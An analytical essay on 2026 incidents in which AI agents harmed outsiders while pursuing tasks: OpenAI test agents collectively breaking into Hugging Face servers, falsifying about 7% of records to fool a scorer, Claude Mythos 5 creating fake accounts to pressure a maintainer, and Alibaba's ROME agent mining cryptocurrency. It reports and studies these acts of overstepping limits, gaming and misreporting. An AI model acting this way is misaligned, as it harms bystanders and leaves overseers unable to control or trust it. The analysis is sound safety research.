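AI agents already work for days at a time on goals that people assign them, and in 2026 some of them attacked outsiders' computer systems while doing so. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and these agents are far weaker than one would be, so they can't show what it would do. But their behavior is evidence on the narrower question of whether a system that nobody made hostile will harm bystanders when that helps with its task.

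### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and the other was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw, which the agent must use to capture a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The instructions ruled out any other method and warned the agent that it would fail if it used one.

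According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and with other safeguards reduced, so that the test would measure their full ability. Many of the tasks also seem to have had no honest solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw.

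OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that an agent with an impossible task left a note where other agents could find it, asking for ideas. About 1,200 agents joined the exchange and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

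The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. OpenAI found evidence only on July 20 that its own agents might be responsible.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI's report describes the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding the solutions online. It calls this *reward hacking*, which means earning a good score without doing the task as intended. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, had expected to find the same motive. But *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They thought an automated scorer might also check how they had obtained the flag, so they looked for ways to fool it and searched Hugging Face's systems for information about how the scorer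 worked.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label each agent's apparent motive or motives.

| Apparent motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
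| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Doing a job that another agent had assigned | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely. The same AI model classified about 60% of the agents as mainly seeking information about the scorer and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or records. The two reports therefore differ mostly in emphasis, since either kind of information might have helped an agent pass. None of the listed motives involves wanting to hurt Hugging Face.

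The agents had read a paper on ExploitGym that led them to expect the scorer to check how they obtained their flags. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's version didn't check this, so each agent could have received full marks by handing in its flag. Like the paperclip agent that keeps recounting, they had what they needed but kept looking for ways it might not count, though the paper gave them a better reason to worry.

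One agent made almost the same calculation as the one behind the second premise. It had prepared a trick that might have passed the scorer without the flag, but it was already more than 90% sure that the flag would work. It estimated that the trick would help in less than 5% of cases and might carry a risk above 20%. The net gain was therefore about 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15, and the agent abandoned the trick shortly before submitting its answer.

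Other agents took risks that did not improve their own scores. Several tested cheating methods that could wreck their own runs, so that the rest could learn from the results. One hesitated to give up its very large remaining budget, but decided that its chances of success were already close to zero and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." This behavior can still fit premise 3, because survival is useful only as a means to a goal, and an agent that expects to fail anyway has little use for it.

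That doesn't explain why agents so often shared discoveries when they gained nothing by sharing. An agent that cared only about its own score would have used other agents' work without sharing its own. OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate with other agents, and this behavior may have carried over to agents with separate tasks.

### Whether they knew it was wrong

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was not part of their task. One noted that it was outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time joined the attack.

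There were exceptions. One agent judged the activity malicious and did not take part. Another proposed to the group that it email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. A third vetoed this as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the agent that had proposed it complied. These agents do not seem to have been strictly indifferent to other people's interests, but they rarely gave those interests enough weight to change what they did. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

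Agents falsified entries in about 7% of the records. In their written reasoning, they described this as a way to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators found very little there about deceiving people. Cotra points out that people reviewing the incident might have had to rely on the same records.

In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the computer security specialist Alan Woodward says the AI did not go rogue, because it had a task and cheated to complete it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, accepts the word "rogue" because the behaviour was so far from what OpenAI intended, but not if it means that the model had developed malicious goals. The two disagree about whether the system did as it was told, since nobody had told it to hack another company, but neither suggests that it was hostile.

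Cotra considers the incident far more severe than any developers had previously disclosed. Compared with the reward hacking known six months earlier, it felt to Cotra like more than halfway to a full AI takeover. That impression seems to fit the agents' abilities better than their aims. They gained a great deal of access but apparently wanted it for a test that would soon be over, whereas an AI that wanted to take over would need an aim that outlasted the task. An agent that had been coordinating much of the cheating appeared to lose interest in Hugging Face once a search found no connection to its own task.

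### Pressure on a real programmer

That month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, discovered a smaller but more personal attack in its own tests. It had given Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a common hacking exercise in which the model must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the safety filters off.

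Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The code was not added to the project, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Across all the models AISI checked, there were 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to AISI figures given in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

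Nothing in these accounts suggests that Mythos 5 had anything against the maintainer, who was an obstacle to getting its code accepted. It might also have believed that no real person was involved. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in AISI's simulated repeats of the exercise, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. Anthropic lists motivated reasoning among the problems behind this and other incidents.

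That belief may not explain all of the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that the model frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

This is some evidence of indifference, because a system that gives people's interests real weight should hold back when it expects real people to suffer. The evidence is limited because the model may not have seen the situation the same way while attacking as it did when answering the question. These were simulations, and the model may have suspected that. The researchers saw similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5.

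Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, newer models that think the situation is real might attack as often as Mythos 5 did.

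Attacks like these seem to be rare, at least in Anthropic's records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models got into real systems. In all of them, the model was doing an assigned hacking exercise and had wrongly been told that it had no internet access, so it had some reason to think its targets were simulated. Anthropic first found three of the cases among about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. A wider search of 481 million transcripts of many kinds found nothing else as severe. In most of those transcripts, the model probably had no opportunity to attack anybody, so the wider search is weak evidence of what it would do if it had one.

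### Computing power for cryptocurrency

Omohundro's chess robot also steals resources, and a report from December 2025 describes something similar. Teams at the Chinese company Alibaba had been training ROME, an AI agent that writes and runs computer programs. According to *Let It Flow*, their paper on the system, they first took security alerts from their own servers for an ordinary break-in, but the alerts turned out to match the agent's activity during reinforcement learning. Among other things, the agent had diverted processors meant for training to mining cryptocurrency, which no prompt had asked it to do.

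The developers called the mining an instrumental side effect of training an agent to use tools. Money is useful for almost any goal, so mining is the sort of behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts. But it's hard to see how the coins would have helped an agent whose task was to write programs, or how it would have spent them. It may have been following a pattern from the many mining scripts online. The case shows that an agent can take resources nobody offered it, but it is weak evidence that the agent wanted them for a purpose.

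### Did the old argument predict this?

The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, calls the Hugging Face incident "exactly what has been predicted". The agents closely resemble Omohundro's robot, since they broke into other people's computers for a test score, without malice.

OpenAI's training records may be even better evidence, because they show agents with unrelated tasks seeking access that nobody had given them. One agent had to fill in a spreadsheet but couldn't open the files it needed, so it tried to get unauthorised access to the internet. Another needed a protein database and looked for it using a login token that somebody else had left exposed online. A third had to make a social media post show a particular time. The website had no way to do this, so the agent took administrator control of the computer.

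This is what instrumental convergence would look like on a small scale. However, the same company trained all these agents and rewarded them for results. That training may have given them a shared habit, in which case they are not independent examples of different minds arriving at the same strategy.

Arepo (2026) rejects the idea entirely in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, arguing that its definition has been so murky that it may never have made a meaningful prediction about the world. Arepo adds that similar predictions, made before there was any evidence, have seldom come true. The sacrifices at Hugging Face show why the first objection is serious. If the agents had fought to keep their runs going, supporters could have cited the usefulness of survival. Some gave up their runs instead, and supporters can reply, as above, that survival was no longer useful to them, but a thesis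 that fits both outcomes didn't predict either one.

The charge seems too sweeping if it includes Omohundro's 2008 talk, in which he specifically predicted that a system with a harmless goal would break into other machines and take resources. It is fairer as a complaint that the thesis doesn't specify how often agents will do this, how far they will go, or which agents will hold back. The formal theorems are more precise, but only about agents whose goals are random or unknown.

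### What the laboratories trained for

In *Who Taught the Models to Do That?*, Drew Breunig (2026), who writes about AI, looks to developers' choices for an explanation and complains that news reports play up the agents' initiative and hardly mention the people who trained them. AI companies have spent years making their models more persistent, more proactive and better at working together, because customers don't want a programming assistant that gives up. Breunig argues that the agents at Hugging Face combined those same abilities.

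OpenAI's own findings support much of this. The research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, had been trained to be highly persistent. The more reasoning OpenAI allowed an agent, the more likely it was to end up on the message board. During earlier training, the agent that took over a computer to change the time on a post was rewarded for it, as was an agent that copied a hidden reference answer instead of writing its own program. Both cheating and tampering with the surrounding systems became more common as training went on.

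Instructions also made a large difference. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran the test with the software and standing instructions that its customers' programming agents use, and the tendency to break into systems outside the task fell by more than 99%. This suggests that not every capable agent with a goal inevitably behaves this way, because telling it to stay within bounds would not then have helped so much.

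Breunig's explanation is still consistent with the danger argument. OpenAI wanted persistence and got break-ins as well, which is roughly what Byrnes would expect from training that rewards results. But the explanation does suggest that the behaviour comes from particular training choices, which developers may be able to change. It is less clear whether they can do so and still sell agents that finish difficult work.

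### Seeking power without a workable plan

Carlsmith's employee does not hack the payment system if she thinks she will get caught. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, warns that an AI might judge such things poorly. Taylor argues that a model could learn to seek power through reinforcement learning, or from the character it has learned to play, even if power is not useful to it. It might also be excellent at hacking, where success is easy to check, but bad at judging whether a hack serves a larger plan. Such a model could take dangerous steps toward a takeover that had no realistic chance of success.

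In the risky takeover from the earlier table, the AI had a 50% chance of success. By Carlsmith's formula, trying was worth 0.49 to it, compared with 0.90 for not trying. If the AI wrongly believed its chance was 95%, it would value trying at 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93 and go ahead. Making a takeover harder protects people from AIs that can tell it is harder. For AIs that can't, Taylor recommends limiting the options they have in the first place.

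Parts of the Hugging Face incident fit this description. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting. They spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. But they were trying to get a passing score, and there is little sign that they valued access for its own sake. ROME's mining is perhaps a better match, though stealing a few hours of computing is far from an attempt to seize power.

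### Experiments that could separate the explanations

More than one of these explanations could be true of the same agent. It might learn during training that extra access tends to help, as in Breunig's account, and later seek access because it expects that to help again, as in the old argument. Researchers would have to change one factor at a time to tell the explanations apart.

Researchers could start by varying whether access would help with the task. An agent that seeks passwords and servers only when they would help is treating them as a means, while one that seeks them just as often when they plainly wouldn't help has the sort of habit that worries Taylor. OpenAI's figures give some support to the first possibility. The 198 unsolved tasks made up only 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come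 up as any other. But agents with easier tasks may have finished before they found the board. To check this, researchers could keep such agents running after they had succeeded, with time and computing power to spare. That would also test the second premise, because a strict maximiser would keep looking for ways to make its success more certain.

A developer could test Breunig's explanation by training two copies of one model to similar levels of ability, rewarding one for never giving up and the other for reporting honestly when a task is impossible. Anthropic already uses a set of impossible programming tasks to see whether its models admit defeat or cheat. If only the persistent copy broke out of its test environment, the choice of training would be the main cause, but if both did, ability and a goal would seem to be enough to cause a breakout. The developer would have to keep both copies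 from realising that they were in a test, which seems to be getting harder, judging by the newer Claude models.

Supporters of instrumental convergence could answer Arepo's charge by predicting, before the next model is tested, which resources it will seek, on which tasks and in what share of runs. They could also state which results would count against the idea. Someone else could make a rival forecast from the simpler rule that the model will do more of whatever earned it rewards in training. If the rival forecast were just as accurate on tasks unlike any in training, instrumental convergence would not have improved the predictions.
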